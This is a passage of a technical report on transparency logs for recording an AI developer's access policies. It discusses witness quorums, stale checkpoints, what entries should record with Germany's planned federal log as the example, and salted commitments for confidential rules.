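Witness lists that partly overlap can fail in the same way. Suppose the policy decision point and the monitors each have a list of seven witnesses and a quorum of five, and four witnesses appear on both lists. There are ten different witnesses, so the two quorums need not share any (5 + 5 − 10 = 0). The administrator can get R3 signed by the three witnesses only on the policy decision point's list and two of the shared ones, and R3* by the three only on the monitors' list and the other two shared ones, without any witness lying. With five shared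 witnesses, the administrator would need one colluder, and with all seven shared, three.

The two quorums don't have to be equal. If the policy decision point requires cosignatures from p of n witnesses and the monitors require m, a split view needs at least p + m − n colluders. Valsorda mentions a setup where ordinary users need cosignatures from three of ten witness operators, so that outages rarely affect them. Monitors then need eight of ten, so that the two quorums share at least one witness (3 + 8 − 10 = 1). This prevents a split view if every witness is honest, but a single colluder can make one possible.

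An AI developer could use the same idea with a wider margin. If the policy decision point required cosignatures from four of seven witnesses and the monitors required six, a split view would still take three colluding witnesses. The developer could change its rules while three witnesses were offline, and only the monitors would have to wait for the missing cosignatures. Monitors can usually wait longer than an engineer fixing a security hole, although a bad rule can do more damage during a long delay.

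Möller also suggests hiding a witness's identity until the log has committed to a checkpoint. If the log can't identify the witness making a request, it can't reliably give one tree to the first group and another to the second. In the protocol described above, the log contacts each witness by name, so that protocol lacks this protection and depends on the quorum alone.

The list of witnesses also needs protection, because an administrator who can edit it on the policy decision point can replace all seven with programs they control. Sigsum publishes named lists with their quorum rules. In *Named policies for Sigsum*, Rudberg (2026) explains that a published list should never change and that a new set of witnesses gets a new name. Rudberg acknowledges that anyone who compiles the software can still alter the list, so the fixed name helps people notice a change but cannot prevent one.

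### Stale checkpoints

A quorum ensures that all accepted checkpoints belong to one history, but some people may still have an old checkpoint. Suppose the administrator gives up on the decoy and logs the real v2. The witnesses cosign R3, and the policy decision point loads the new rule. When the monitors ask for the latest checkpoint, the administrator resends the size-two checkpoint. Its cosignatures are genuine, so the monitors conclude that nothing has changed.

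Sigsum's developers call this a slow-down attack. Sigsum's *checkpoint timestamp* (2021) notes that an investigator could not prove afterwards that the log or any witness had done anything wrong. One remedy is to date the checkpoints and have monitors accept only recent ones. The attack then works only if the attacker can also tamper with the relevant clocks.

Monitors can detect an old checkpoint from the times in its cosignatures. If the limit is 24 hours and the newest cosignatures are 25 hours old, the monitors should raise an alarm. The administrator can't refresh the old checkpoint for long, because the five witnesses that signed R3 won't go back to signing a checkpoint of size two. Even if two of those five collude with the administrator, only four witnesses could sign it again, one short of the quorum.

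When no rules change, the log has to request new cosignatures on the same tree. Valsorda's key server does so once a day. The first version of Valsorda's monitoring program didn't check the dates, and fixing this took about 15 lines of code. In Sigsum's stricter early design, witnesses fetched checkpoints at least once a minute and rejected any more than five minutes old, so a new entry could take 5 to 10 minutes to collect its cosignatures. On the key server, where the log contacts the witnesses itself, this takes less than a second.

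For access rules, an hourly refresh with a limit of two hours would be a reasonable start. It wouldn't stop an administrator from using a permission in the first two hours, but the entry would stay in the log for the monitors to find.

### Dating a rule change

Old checkpoints limit how far the developer can backdate an entry, and cosignatures make that limit more precise. If Monday's checkpoint covers two entries and Tuesday's covers three, the third entered the log between those checkpoints. The witnesses supply the times, so the administrator can't choose them.

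Suppose the administrator adds v2 to the log on 14 March with a false start date of 11 March, to cover a download on 12 March. Five witnesses had cosigned the checkpoint of size two at noon on 13 March, and five cosigned the checkpoint of size three at 2 a.m. on 14 March. An investigator can therefore tell that v2 was added within those 14 hours.

If the policy decision point also requires five cosignatures, the quorum rules out any claim by the administrator that v2 was already in the log on 11 March, under a larger checkpoint that the monitors never received. An honest witness that signed size two at noon on 13 March had not signed a larger tree before then. Only the two remaining witnesses and at most two colluders could have signed one, and the policy decision point would not have loaded v2 with only four cosignatures. This argument would fail if the policy decision point accepted rules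 without cosignatures, because v2 could then have taken effect days before it reached the log.

Investigators can date a change more narrowly if witnesses cosign more often. Hourly cosignatures would shrink the 14-hour window to about one hour. Witnesses' clocks can be wrong, and colluding witnesses can record any time they like. Taking the median of the five times solves most of this problem, because two false times can't push the median earlier or later than all three correct ones.

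### Gossip, newspapers, blockchains and social graphs

Gossip is the exchange of checkpoints among a log's users. One proposal for Certificate Transparency had browsers pass checkpoints to websites, which would forward them to auditors. The proposal expired in 2018 without becoming a standard. Browsers have no usual way to contact each other, and gossip exposes a split view only after somebody has accepted the false tree. Gossip suits a policy decision point even less, because the administrator controls the network that carries the messages. Cosignatures come with the policy version, so the policy decision point can check them without contacting anyone.

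Printing a hash in a newspaper is an older way to make everyone see the same one. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta of the American laboratory Bellcore described in 1991 how to date documents by linking their hashes. Their company, Surety, later printed a hash every week in the classified pages of *The New York Times*. Nobody can quietly replace a newspaper that thousands of homes and libraries have already received. But the administrator's permission under v2 lasted only three days, and the policy decision point would have loaded and dropped it before the next weekly hash appeared. The newspaper also prints whatever its customer sends, so someone still has to check that each week's tree extends the last.

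A public blockchain is faster than a newspaper. The developer could put each root in a transaction on Bitcoin, which adds a block about every ten minutes, though many users wait for six blocks before they consider a transaction settled. Everyone who follows the blockchain then sees the same roots in the same order. As with a newspaper, nobody checks that one root extends another. Verifiers also have to agree on which transactions count, or the developer could publish R3 in one place and R3* in another. A policy decision point would have to follow the blockchain itself or trust an administrator's computer to report what it contains. A blockchain could be a useful backup record of cosigned checkpoints, but it is a poor substitute for the witnesses.

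Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh (2026), in *Fortress*, try to avoid relying on any outside service by using the contact lists in a messaging app. In each round, the company's server is supposed to send every user the same data, such as the root of a log. Each user signs what they received and sends it to their contacts through that server. The server can't forge the signatures, so sending different roots to users who are each other's contacts would expose it.

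People lose their phones and need new keys, so a dishonest server could announce a fake key for someone and impersonate that person. Fortress has users accept a contact's new key only after a majority of that contact's other contacts report the same one. Many people have few contacts in common, so the method also gives each user the keys of their contacts' contacts. The person with the new phone has to reach one contact outside the app, perhaps to scan a code in person.

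Kucherenko and colleagues prove that in every round either all users get the same data or at least one honest user gets proof of misbehaviour that anyone can check. The result assumes that everyone is online in every round and that the server hasn't compromised users who are too close together in the network of contacts. They describe their system as a first demonstration that the idea can work and not yet ready for deployment.

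An AI developer's employees also form a social network and could compare roots with each other. But the company manages their work laptops, so an administrator could compromise a whole team at once, a case the proof does not cover. A policy decision point has no social network through which to check its root. Using seven outside witnesses is simpler and requires no work from the staff.

### What the 2026 formal analysis proved

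In *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, Treitz and Künnemann (2026) examined Certificate Transparency with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol and can prove that none exists within a given model. In their model, the attacker controls the network, but signatures and Merkle proofs work perfectly. They asked whether, after a browser accepts a false certificate, the evidence would identify everyone responsible and nobody else.

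In plain Certificate Transparency, a monitor can detect a false certificate and assign blame if the logs and the monitor are honest. The verification tool Tamarin found an attack that works when a log is dishonest. A certificate authority issues a false certificate, and the log issues a promise to include it but shows the monitor a tree without it. The monitor therefore never sees the certificate and has no reason to blame anyone.

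Gossip helps only partly. If a browser gives the monitor a checkpoint that conflicts with the monitor's own, the monitor can prove that the log has split its history. But the monitor still lacks the certificate, so it can't tell whether the certificate authority did anything wrong. A dishonest log could hide a legitimate certificate and cast suspicion on an innocent authority.

The best result came from a scheme that Chrome already uses. Users who opt in send Google a random selection of the certificates they encounter, along with the logs' promises to include them, and Google checks the logs. Because Google, acting as the monitor, receives the certificate itself, it can identify both a dishonest authority and a dishonest log. The remaining attack is for the monitor to ignore a false certificate it receives. Treitz and Künnemann showed that signed receipts from the monitor would expose this,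 though they describe the receipts as only a sketch.

Chrome checks only a sample of certificates. If it checks each one with probability p, the chance of catching at least one of n false certificates is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For the certificates Chrome doesn't check, browsers still depend on honest logs. A certificate's promises come from two logs in a pool of seven or eight, and an attacker can choose which two. Treitz and Künnemann therefore conclude that at least six of seven logs, or seven of eight, must be honest.

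Their models do not include witnesses, so they are not evidence for or against the quorum calculation above. That calculation holds if enough witnesses follow the protocol, but a formal check of the whole exchange, including resets and lost messages, would still be worthwhile.

If gossip revealed two conflicting checkpoints, they would prove that the developer had split its log, but investigators would still need the text of v2 to learn what the administrator was hiding. The policy decision point should therefore keep every version it loads, and ideally send a copy to someone outside the administrator's control. Chrome samples certificates because browsers encounter so many, but a policy decision point that loads ten versions a day can report all of them, which makes p equal to one. The administrator could block the reports, but the recipient would notice if they stopped.

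### The witnesses available today

Sigsum is the closest existing system to the design described here. It logs signatures rather than access rules, so that the owner of a signing key can discover if somebody else has used it. In the threat model in Möller's poster on the project, the attacker controls the owner's key, the log and a few of the witnesses. The poster also lists emergency access and shell access (direct command-line access to a server) among the possible uses. Both closely resemble permission to copy model weights.

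The software for logs is more mature than the arrangements for witnesses. Sigsum's *Documentation for users* listed the Sigsum log protocol as a stable first version in early 2025, when the witness protocol was still a release candidate. According to Sigsum's release notes, a later update to the log protocol contained only minor corrections. Google's witnesses follow version 0.1.0 of C2SP's witness protocol. C2SP has begun to recommend signatures that should withstand quantum computers.

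Sigsum's first list for production use has two logs and three witnesses. The witnesses belong to Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad and Tillitis, three companies with the same parent, as Rudberg points out. Whoever controls the parent company might be able to direct all three witnesses, so it is safer to count them as one in the quorum formula.

Google earlier planned to spread witnesses around the world on small dedicated devices called ArmoredWitness. Transparency.dev reports that trusted custodians hold 15 devices. Because one Google team is responsible for all of them, Transparency.dev treats them as a single unit when considering reputation. Having separate custodians still makes it harder for anyone to coerce the whole group.

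The Witness Network brings together witnesses from different organisations and publishes lists of logs for them to serve. To join, Valsorda submitted a short description of the key server's log, and a handful of witnesses added it automatically. Several of the network's witnesses are still for testing:

| Operator | Running now | Production witness |
|---|---|---|
| Google | One development and one staging witness | In preparation as of April 2026 |
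| Geomys | One staging witness | None described |
| IPng Networks | One testing and one staging witness | Under construction in November 2026, with no launch date |

Google tells users not to rely on its development witness for any reason and warns that it may reset the witness without notice. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes a witness for staging, which means a trial run under nearly real conditions. The witness uses ordinary software keys, and a failure at night won't wake an engineer. It also runs the newest development version of its software, which makes bugs more likely. IPng Networks, a small Swiss internet company, promises to support its witnesses until December 2029 but operates them on a best-effort basis.

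Witnesses have enough capacity to serve a policy log. IPng Networks tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs and 600 requests a second. A policy log with hourly refreshes and ten rule changes a day would send each witness 34 requests a day, well below the daily maximum of 1,440 that Valsorda's key server registered for.

Independence is harder to obtain. Google, Geomys, IPng Networks and the companies behind Sigsum are four separate groups, and only the Sigsum companies have witnesses on a production list. Even if all four offered production witnesses, a quorum of three would tolerate only one colluding witness and one unavailable witness. To tolerate two of each, a developer would need at least three more organisations, such as auditors or public bodies, willing to run a witness for years.

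## What the log must record, with Germany's federal access-policy log as the example

Witnesses make sure that everyone receives the same entries, without ever reading them. If the entries leave out something that affects access decisions, an investigator can have a genuine log and still be unable to tell who could have copied the model weights on a given date. Germany's public administration has published a detailed plan for a log of access rules, which gives AI developers a useful starting point for deciding what to include.

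### Why Germany wants a log

German authorities share basic digital services, such as mailboxes and payment systems. Other public and private software uses these services through APIs, which let one program send requests to another. Each service currently has its own procedure for deciding which programs to let in. The IT-Planungsrat, the council in which Germany's federal and state governments coordinate their IT, wants a common system instead, and its *Zielarchitektur föderale API-Autorisierungsinfrastruktur* (2026) sets out the design.

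Administrators would manage the rules centrally, while each basic service ran its own policy decision point. Each point would regularly fetch the rules and data it needs from the centre and keep a copy, so it could still make decisions when the centre was offline.

The services would therefore depend on a centre they can't check. If someone tampered with the central rules, the policy decision points would apply the false version and no service would notice. The project's architecture decision records, which document each major design choice and its alternatives, give a transparency log as the solution to this risk. Because many organisations would take part and they trust one another to different degrees, IT-Planungsrat concludes that an audit system that relies on trusting the log's operator is not good enough. It rejects ordinary audit logs for that reason.

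One of the project's principles is that trust should rest on protocols and processes, not on institutions. According to Lane (2026), in *Trust in Protocols, Not Institutions*, the planners reason that even public bodies have sometimes broken the law, either because of an insider or because they had strong incentives to exploit a legal grey area. Such misconduct can do more damage, and do it faster, in a highly automated system than on paper. An AI developer is a single company, so it lacks the mutual distrust between German authorities, but outsiders investigating its leadership have the same reason not to rely on the log's operator.

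### What the German log would contain

The log would take raw events from three central systems:

| Source | Logged events |
|---|---|
| Directory of organisations and software | Issuing and revoking the signed statements that identify a program; blocking and unblocking programs; blocking organisations; withdrawing and restoring access; changing registrations |
| Central policy infrastructure | Creating, changing and deleting rules; the progress of copying them to the services; the policy version delivered to each policy decision point |
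| Identity provider | Changing an organisation's attributes or how reliably they have been verified; adding, changing or removing connections to outside identity systems |

The delivery record is especially useful to an investigator. Suppose the fictional developer keeps model weights in two data centres, each with its own policy decision point. Version v3, which ends the administrator's permission to copy weights, enters the log on 17 March. The first policy decision point fetches it within minutes. The second has lost its connection and, as in the German design, keeps using its last good copy, v2. If the administrator downloads the weights from the second data centre on 18 March, the system permits it, although v3 forbids it. Without a delivery record, investigators might look for a break-in that never happened.

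However, the centre writes this record itself, and the German log excludes events from the policy decision points. An entry therefore shows what the centre reported sending, but provides little evidence of which rules the policy decision point then applied.

The log also excludes the services' other components, so it would not cover individual access requests. The plan is inconsistent here, because its system overview lists authorisation decisions among the things the log records. The log also omits detailed permissions inside a service. The centre decides whether a program may use a service at all, and the groups of authorities responsible for each field set the detailed permissions. An AI developer that drew the same boundary could miss permissions set directly on the server storing the weights. Under the decision records, the central log also excludes personal and organisational data.

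The most awkward omission is the risk score, which a separate monitoring system would calculate for each program from security events collected across all the services. A policy decision point could then refuse a risky program without waiting for new rules. IT-Planungsrat leaves the scores out of the log because they are judgements derived from events, and because outages or configuration changes can distort them. That is a fair reason not to treat a score as evidence of wrongdoing, but the score can still change an access decision. If a high score is all that keeps a program out, anyone who can lower it can let the program back in without changing a rule or creating a log entry.

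The central systems would write to the log and to the monitoring system in parallel, so that a failure of one would not damage the other. Under the plan, speed is essential for monitoring but not for the log. An AI developer should consider it essential for both, because some permissions are short-lived.

### Who would run and read it

The directory, the identity provider and the central policy infrastructure would each run in a separate operating environment, with separate operational responsibilities. The log and the monitoring system would share a fourth environment. An intruder in one environment would create mismatches with the records in the other three, and IT-Planungsrat argues that only someone who secretly controlled all four at once could hide an intervention completely.

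This is a clear improvement on the fictional developer, where one administrator manages both the rules and their history, but the argument still claims too much. An intruder in the policy infrastructure could change a rule without reporting it to the log or the monitoring system. The records of those two systems would still agree, so the change would come to light only if somebody compared the log with the copies of the rules at the services. A single body would also direct the operation of all four environments. Separate staff make a lone insider's work harder, but they are weaker protection against an order from that body.

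Outside auditors could read the log without special privileges. They could download all of it, request inclusion and consistency proofs, and check the operator's signature on each checkpoint. Nobody could delete an entry, even one that recorded a mistake. The planners chose this rule so that abuses would stay visible.

The design does not yet include witnesses. In their chapters on the log, the long version and the short version that IT-Planungsrat published on the same day describe only the operator's signature. Both list witnesses among the open questions. The long version notes that suitable software exists, but leaves open whether and how Germany should use it. Without witnesses, the claim that auditors can verify the log without trusting its operator is only partly true, because the operator could still show different versions of the log to different parties.

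### The choice of software and the pilot

The planners provisionally chose Tessera, an open-source library for building tiled logs. They decided against writing their own software because a mistake in the cryptography would undermine tamper evidence, the one property that sets the log apart from an ordinary one. Trillian, Tessera's predecessor, already runs in production elsewhere, but choosing it would probably mean a migration later. Rekor, another open-source log, is designed for software signatures, and several other programs handle only website certificates. The administration's open-source requirement ruled out commercial products.

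Tessera has been used in production mainly for logs of certificates and software signatures, which are public and have far more entries than an access-policy log. IT-Planungsrat therefore recommends a trial under realistic conditions first. The trial will also require decisions that nobody has made yet, including which fields an entry should have, what format to store entries in, and how long to keep them.

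*Föderale API-Autorisierungsinfrastruktur* (Hoose and Altmann, 2026) presented a pilot plan in May 2026, ahead of a council vote scheduled for 17 June. The budget was 500,000 euros for about nine months. The pilot starts with a demonstration using simulated services, and tests the permission system on a real one before adding components such as the transparency log. The council appears to have approved the pilot as decision 2026/16, but no results seem to be public yet. Germany's log is therefore a serious plan with government backing, but it doesn't yet show that such a log works in practice.

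### An entry for an AI developer

Since Germany has not defined its entries, an AI developer would have to design its own. The test of a good entry is whether an investigator who has only the log can work out what the rules permitted at a given time, who changed them and where they applied. For v2 of the fictional developer's policy, the entry could look like this:

| Field | Content for v2 |
|---|---|
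| Policy | The complete rules in canonical form |
| Previous version | The hash of v1 |
| Author and approvers | The administrator and one colleague, each with a signature |
| Reason | "Routine clean-up of storage permissions" |
| Computed difference | The administrator gains permission to copy model weights |
| Time of effect | 14 March, 3 a.m. |
| Affected systems | The policy decision points in both data centres |

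**Policy.** A canonical form is a single agreed way of writing a document. Without one, two files containing the same rules can have different hashes because one program reordered the fields or added a space, and an investigator comparing the hashes could not tell this harmless difference from an edit. The canonical form fixes the spacing, the character encoding and the order of anything whose order has no effect. It must keep the rules in their original order if the policy decision point applies the first matching rule, since sorting them could change the decisions.

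The entry should contain the whole policy. If it recorded only that someone had added a line, the investigator would have to replay every change from v0 correctly to find out what v2 permitted. With complete versions, one file and one inclusion proof are enough. Even at 200 kilobytes per version, 10,000 versions would take up 2 gigabytes.

**Previous version.** The hash of the previous version identifies the rules that the author was changing, which the order of entries in the Merkle tree does not. Suppose someone loads an unlogged version, u, between v1 and v2. If the policy decision point reports the hash of whatever it was running before the change, the entry for v2 will contain the hash of u, which matches nothing in the log. An administrator could hide u by typing in the hash of v1, so software on the policy decision point should supply the value. The hash also connects successive versions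 of one policy when several policies share a log.

The log must record the author and approvers of each change. A typed name is weak evidence, because the administrator can type any name. Each approver should sign the canonical policy together with the previous version's hash, using a key the administrator doesn't control, so that the administrator can't attach an old approval to new rules. The signature shows whom to ask about the change, but doesn't prove that the approver read it carefully.

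**Reason.** The stated reason for v2 is misleading, and no log can prevent that. But the developer can have a program compare v1 with v2 and list the permissions that each person gains or loses. Anyone with both versions can repeat the comparison. The words "routine clean-up" would then appear next to a line about copying model weights, which a busy reviewer is less likely to miss. The same comparison could set the flags that Crosby and Wallach proposed for searching a log, so finding every change to the weights rule would not depend on the administrator's honesty.

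**Time of effect and affected systems.** The witnesses' cosignatures limit when an entry could have joined the log, but a rule may take effect later, and at different times in different places. The developer should write the entry before any system loads the rules, so the entry can give only the planned time. Each policy decision point should then confirm which version it loaded and when, and the log should include those confirmations. They would add to what Germany's delivery record provides, since that record comes from the centre. The list of affected systems makes a missing confirmation noticeable. If v3 applies to two policy decision points and only one confirms it, the other may still be using v2.

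### When the rules stay the same but the decision changes

Even a perfect record of the policy text can miss a change in who has access. Consider the rule "members of group G may read the weights". Anyone who can read a file can also copy it, so this rule decides who could have taken the model. Instead of editing the rule, the administrator joins the group for three days:

| | 13 March | 14 March | 17 March |
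|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Members of G may read the weights | Members of G may read the weights | Members of G may read the weights |
| Members of G | Ana, Ben | Ana, Ben, the administrator | Ana, Ben |
| Administrator's request | Deny | Permit | Deny |

The policy's text and hash are the same on all three dates, so a log that records only the text gets no new entry. The witnesses keep cosigning the same root, and every inclusion and consistency proof is valid. In June, an investigator takes the genuine rule, looks up the current members of G, and concludes that the administrator never had access.

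The formula D(P(t), r), which gives the decision on request r under the policy at time t, is therefore missing an input. The decision also depends on M(t), the membership of every group at time t, which the administrator changed without changing P. The full formula is D(P(t), M(t), r).

The German design separates the rules from the data that a policy decision point checks them against, such as the attributes of an organisation or a program. Its log records changes to the rules and to organisations' attributes. That suits a system in which organisations, rather than individuals, own the centrally managed permissions. At an AI developer, the important question is usually which person had access, so the log would have to record the membership of every group that a rule mentions.

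That includes groups within groups. If G contains the whole storage team, anyone who joins the storage team also joins G, even though the list for G still has the same two lines. The developer also needs to record changes from whichever system manages the groups, often a staff directory with its own administrators, who may not know that a particular group gives access to the weights.

### Labels, emergencies and the policy engine

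Many rules refer to labels on files and models rather than to individual items. One rule might let outside testers query any model labelled "ready for testing", and another might forbid everyone outside the weights team to copy files labelled "restricted". An administrator who removes the "restricted" label from the newest model's weights exempts them from the second rule without editing it. The log should therefore record each label change, along with a hash of the file. If it identified the file only by name, the administrator could rename the real weights and move the label to an empty file with the old name.

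Copying the weights creates a similar problem, because the rule doesn't cover a copy made without the label. The safest arrangement is to deny access to any unlabelled file of weights and to log the first label it receives.

Emergency access is an exception that the rules allow in advance, such as letting the on-call engineer override a refusal during an outage. The policy's wording can stay the same for years while engineers use the exception every week, so the log needs an entry each time someone activates it. The entry should give the person, the systems, the reason, the approver, and the times at which access starts and ends. A two-hour permission is then as visible in the log as a permanent one. If the end time is fixed, a forgotten permission expires on its own.

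The German log would include comparable exceptions, such as blocking a program or restoring its access. It omits risk scores, however, which has the same effect as leaving exceptions out. An AI developer that used such scores would have to record each change that could reverse a decision to grant or refuse access.

Changes to the policy engine, the software inside the policy decision point that interprets the rules, can also change a decision. Suppose one rule permits the weights team to copy weights, another forbids contractors to do so, and a contractor joins the team. An engine that gives priority to prohibitions denies the contractor's request to copy weights. If an update or a changed setting makes the engine give priority to permissions instead, it permits the same request, even though the rules, group members and labels have not changed.

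IT-Planungsrat requires the same engine at the centre and at every service, so that they all interpret the rules identically, but has not yet chosen one. A developer's log should contain a hash of the engine's program and of its settings, and the developer should keep old copies so that investigators can run them. Updates rarely reach every machine at the same time, so each policy decision point should include its engine version when it confirms which rules it has loaded.

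### Making all of this one version

The simplest way to handle these inputs is to treat them as part of the policy version. Let P be the rules, M the group memberships, A the asset labels, X the active exceptions and E the engine with its settings, all in canonical form. Writing H for SHA-256 and || for joining strings, the developer can compute one hash for the whole state:

```
S = H( H(P) || H(M) || H(A) || H(X) || H(E) )
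```

If the administrator joins G, H(M) changes and so does S. This creates a new policy version, which needs its own entry with an author, approvers and a reason. The entry can contain the new membership lists in full and only the hashes (128 bytes in total) of the four unchanged parts, as long as the log already holds their text.

This produces many more entries than rule changes alone. A large developer might see 100 relevant changes to groups, labels and exceptions a day, or 36,500 a year. The Merkle tree would then have 16 levels after a year, and an inclusion proof would need at most 512 bytes. The log could easily handle this volume, but people reading it would find it harder, because the one dangerous change could be among dozens of entries about new employees joining their teams.

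Some inputs, such as the time of day or the machine an engineer is using, belong to a single request. The policy version can't include these, so they must be in the record of each request.

A developer can test whether its log is missing any inputs by replaying old requests. An auditor takes requests from the access records, looks up the policy version that the relevant policy decision point had loaded at the time of each one, and runs both through the old engine. Each result should match the original decision. If the log covered only the policy text, the replay would deny the administrator's download on 14 March, but the access record would show "permit". The auditor would know from the mismatch that an input was missing, even before anyone knew it was the membership of G.

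The replay can detect a missing input only if it includes a request that the input affected, so it would miss an unlogged permission that nobody has used. The auditor also needs accurate access records, because an administrator who could delete the download from them could hide the mismatch. The test is still a good safeguard against carelessness, which is a more likely cause of an incomplete log than deliberate tampering.

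## Logging confidential rules without publishing them

A log entry detailed enough for an investigator would also be useful to a thief. It would list who may copy the model weights, which systems hold them, and which engineers can override a denial of access during an outage, so a thief would know whom to bribe or impersonate. No developer would publish such entries, but if they stay inside the company, outsiders can't check its later claims about what its rules permitted on a given date.

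US federal courts have a similar problem with surveillance. Judges seal the orders that require technology companies to hand over users' data, because suspects who knew about an order would change their behaviour. The public then can't tell whether investigators, companies and judges are following the law. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) proposed that judges publish a cryptographic commitment to each order and keep the order secret. An AI developer could do the same with each version of its policy.

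### Why a plain hash is not enough

A commitment is a value that fixes a document's content without revealing it. It has to be hiding, so that nobody can work out the document from the commitment, and binding, so that whoever made it can't later show that it matches a different document.

A SHA-256 hash is binding but often not hiding. Suppose the developer publishes a hash of each version of the rules, and a former employee still has a copy of v1. Probably v2 differs by one line that gives somebody a new permission. With 5,000 employees and 200 kinds of permission, there are a million possible lines. The former employee can add each one to v1, hash the result and compare it with the published hash. If the policy is 200 kilobytes and a processor core hashes 500 megabytes a second, trying all million takes less than seven minutes. The canonical form makes guessing easier because it allows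 only one way to write each line.

Plain hashes also reveal repetition. In the running example, v3 removes the one permission that v2 added, so the rules in v3 are identical to those in v1 and have the same hash. Anyone could see that the developer changed something on 14 March and changed it back three days later.

The solution is to add a salt, a random string that the developer keeps secret along with the document. Frankle and colleagues use 256 random bits:

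commitment = SHA-256(document || salt)

The former employee would now also have to guess the salt, which has 2^256 possible values. Every version needs a fresh salt. If v2 and v3 shared one, anyone who received the salt to check v2 could use it to test guesses about the contents of v3.

Some commitments hide a document even from someone with unlimited computing power. The best-known kind, the Pedersen commitment, is binding only as long as the discrete logarithm problem stays hard, and a large quantum computer could solve it. The developer could then pass off any text as the one it had originally committed to. SHA-256 is the better choice for a log that must be secure against the developer.

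### Committing to v2 and opening it

On 14 March, the developer assembles the complete record of v2, including the rules, group members, approvals and stated reason. It then generates a salt, s2, and computes:

```
c2 = SHA-256(v2 || s2)       the commitment, which goes into the log
L2 = SHA-256(0x00 || c2)     the leaf hash in the Merkle tree
```

The tree, checkpoints and cosignatures work as before, except that the third entry is now 32 random-looking bytes. In June, the investigators ask the developer to open it. They receive v2 and s2 and check them as follows:

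1. Hash v2 joined to s2, and compare the result with c2.
2. Hash c2 with the prefix 0x00, which gives L2.
3. Use the inclusion proof (L3, N(0-1) and N(4-6)) to get from L2 to the root R7.
4. Compare R7 with the root in a checkpoint that the witnesses cosigned.

If the administrator has deleted the line about weights, the first check fails. To pass it, they would have to find a salt that makes the altered text hash to c2, which is infeasible. They also could not feasibly have prepared two texts with the same commitment in March.

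The salt also protects the neighbouring entries. The inclusion proof for v2 contains L3, the leaf hash of v3. If the log contained plain text instead of salted commitments, an investigator entitled to see only v2 could use L3 to test guesses about v3.

A developer may want to open only part of a version. It can salt the rules (P), group memberships (M), asset labels (A), exceptions (X) and policy engine (E) separately:

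```
S = H( H(P || sP) || H(M || sM) || H(A || sA) || H(X || sX) || H(E || sE) )
```

An auditor who receives P, its salt sP and the other four hashes can confirm that the rules belong to S without learning who is in any group. But an auditor who saw only the rules would miss the three days that the administrator spent in group G, so anyone investigating who had access needs all five parts.

### Lost salts and missing documents

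If the developer loses s2, it can still show investigators a file that it says is v2, but nobody can check it against c2. If it loses the file instead, the salt is little help unless the investigators have v1 and can guess the missing line, as the former employee did. Otherwise the log proves only that the developer committed to something on 14 March, which could even have been a blank page.

An administrator could delete a salt and blame a failed backup. One safeguard is escrow, in which the developer deposits each document and salt with an outside custodian when it logs the commitment. The custodian should recompute the commitment that day, since a faulty deposit might otherwise go unnoticed until an investigation.

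A single custodian would hold all the company's secrets. Secret sharing avoids this by splitting the data into pieces held by different custodians. For example, any three of five custodians could reconstruct the data, but two would learn nothing. However, a custodian with only one piece can't check that the deposit is genuine. The custodians could test a few old versions each year by reconstructing them, but if they pick 1 version in 100, one sabotaged deposit has a 99% chance of being missed that year.

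A contract or law also needs to require the developer to open its commitments. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge whose criticism of sealing inspired Frankle's team, found that courts often forget sealed orders, so temporary seals become permanent. In the team's design, a judge must publish the date when the seal expires, even if everything else about the order stays secret. A policy log could attach a similar date to each commitment, so that outsiders would know when an opening was overdue.

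A contract could also say that investigators will presume that an unopened version permitted whatever access is in dispute. This would give the company a strong reason to keep its salts safe. It would deter the administrator less, because if v2 might have let anyone copy the weights, investigators would have to suspect everyone.

### Employees' names and the right to erasure

Germany's planned access-policy log would contain no data about people or organisations. Under the IT-Planungsrat's decision, only the responsible organisation's protected local audit logs would link a change to a person. Lane argues that this satisfies European data protection law and makes operators less nervous about opening the shared log to others.

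The rule is hard to reconcile with the planned list of events, which includes blocking organisations and changing their attributes. It also means that only ordinary local logs record who made a change, and a local administrator might be able to edit those. The central log could include a salted commitment to each local record, which would expose such edits without revealing any names. Lane writes as if the central log will contain hashes in place of the sensitive data, but IT-Planungsrat mentions hashes and pseudonyms only as possible approaches.

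The planners have not yet resolved the conflict between an append-only log and the right to erasure in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. A plain hash would not hide a name, because anyone with a staff list could find the match in a fraction of a second. If each name is hashed with its own random salt, the developer can delete the name and the salt while the salted hash stays in the log. Nobody could then test whether a given name matches it. Regulators would still have to decide whether that counts as erasure.

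For an AI developer, this means deliberately deleting the salt. The administrator could then become untraceable within about a month of asking for erasure. The GDPR lets organisations keep data that they need for legal claims, so a developer could keep the salts for a set period of several years before deleting them.

### What the number and timing of entries reveal

Commitments hide the content of a rule change but still reveal its timing. A cluster of entries at 3 a.m. suggests an emergency, and a busy week might mean a new model is about to launch. An intruder who tries a stolen password and sees a new entry ten minutes later may conclude that someone has noticed. Frankle and colleagues warn of the same problem in court. In an area with little crime, news that a particular judge has approved some surveillance could alert a criminal group. They suggest that judges could sign as an unnamed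 member of a larger group of courts, but a log with only one developer has no larger group to provide that anonymity.

A developer can instead add one entry at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has changed. Each entry is a commitment to the list of versions since the previous entry. Because of the salt, a commitment to an empty list looks the same as a commitment to a list of ten. The list must include every version, not just the latest, or a permission granted and withdrawn between two entries would go unrecorded. Auditors also need to open the supposedly empty entries, since an administrator could hide a rule in one.

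Longer intervals between entries hide more but delay the record. With hourly entries, an urgent security fix would either wait up to an hour or take effect before it was in the log. Adding an entry every minute would cut the delay to at most a minute. After a year, the log would have 525,600 entries, its tree would have 20 levels, and an inclusion proof would take up at most 640 bytes. Each witness would receive 1,440 requests a day, just within the limit for Valsorda's key server.

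### Finding the latest version of a named policy

A large developer probably has many policies, such as one for each model and one for emergency access. An outside testing company might have a right to see the policy for the model it tests, but not the names of the other policies, which could reveal unreleased projects. The company would want proof that the version it receives is the latest. A simple log of commitments can't provide that proof unless the developer opens every later entry.

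Key Transparency was built for a similar problem in encrypted messaging, where an app's operator could secretly replace a user's public key and read their messages. *Key Transparency Protocol* (McMillion and Linker, 2026) describes a draft design for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. In messaging, a label identifies a user, and each change of key creates a new version. A policy log would use the policy's name as the label.

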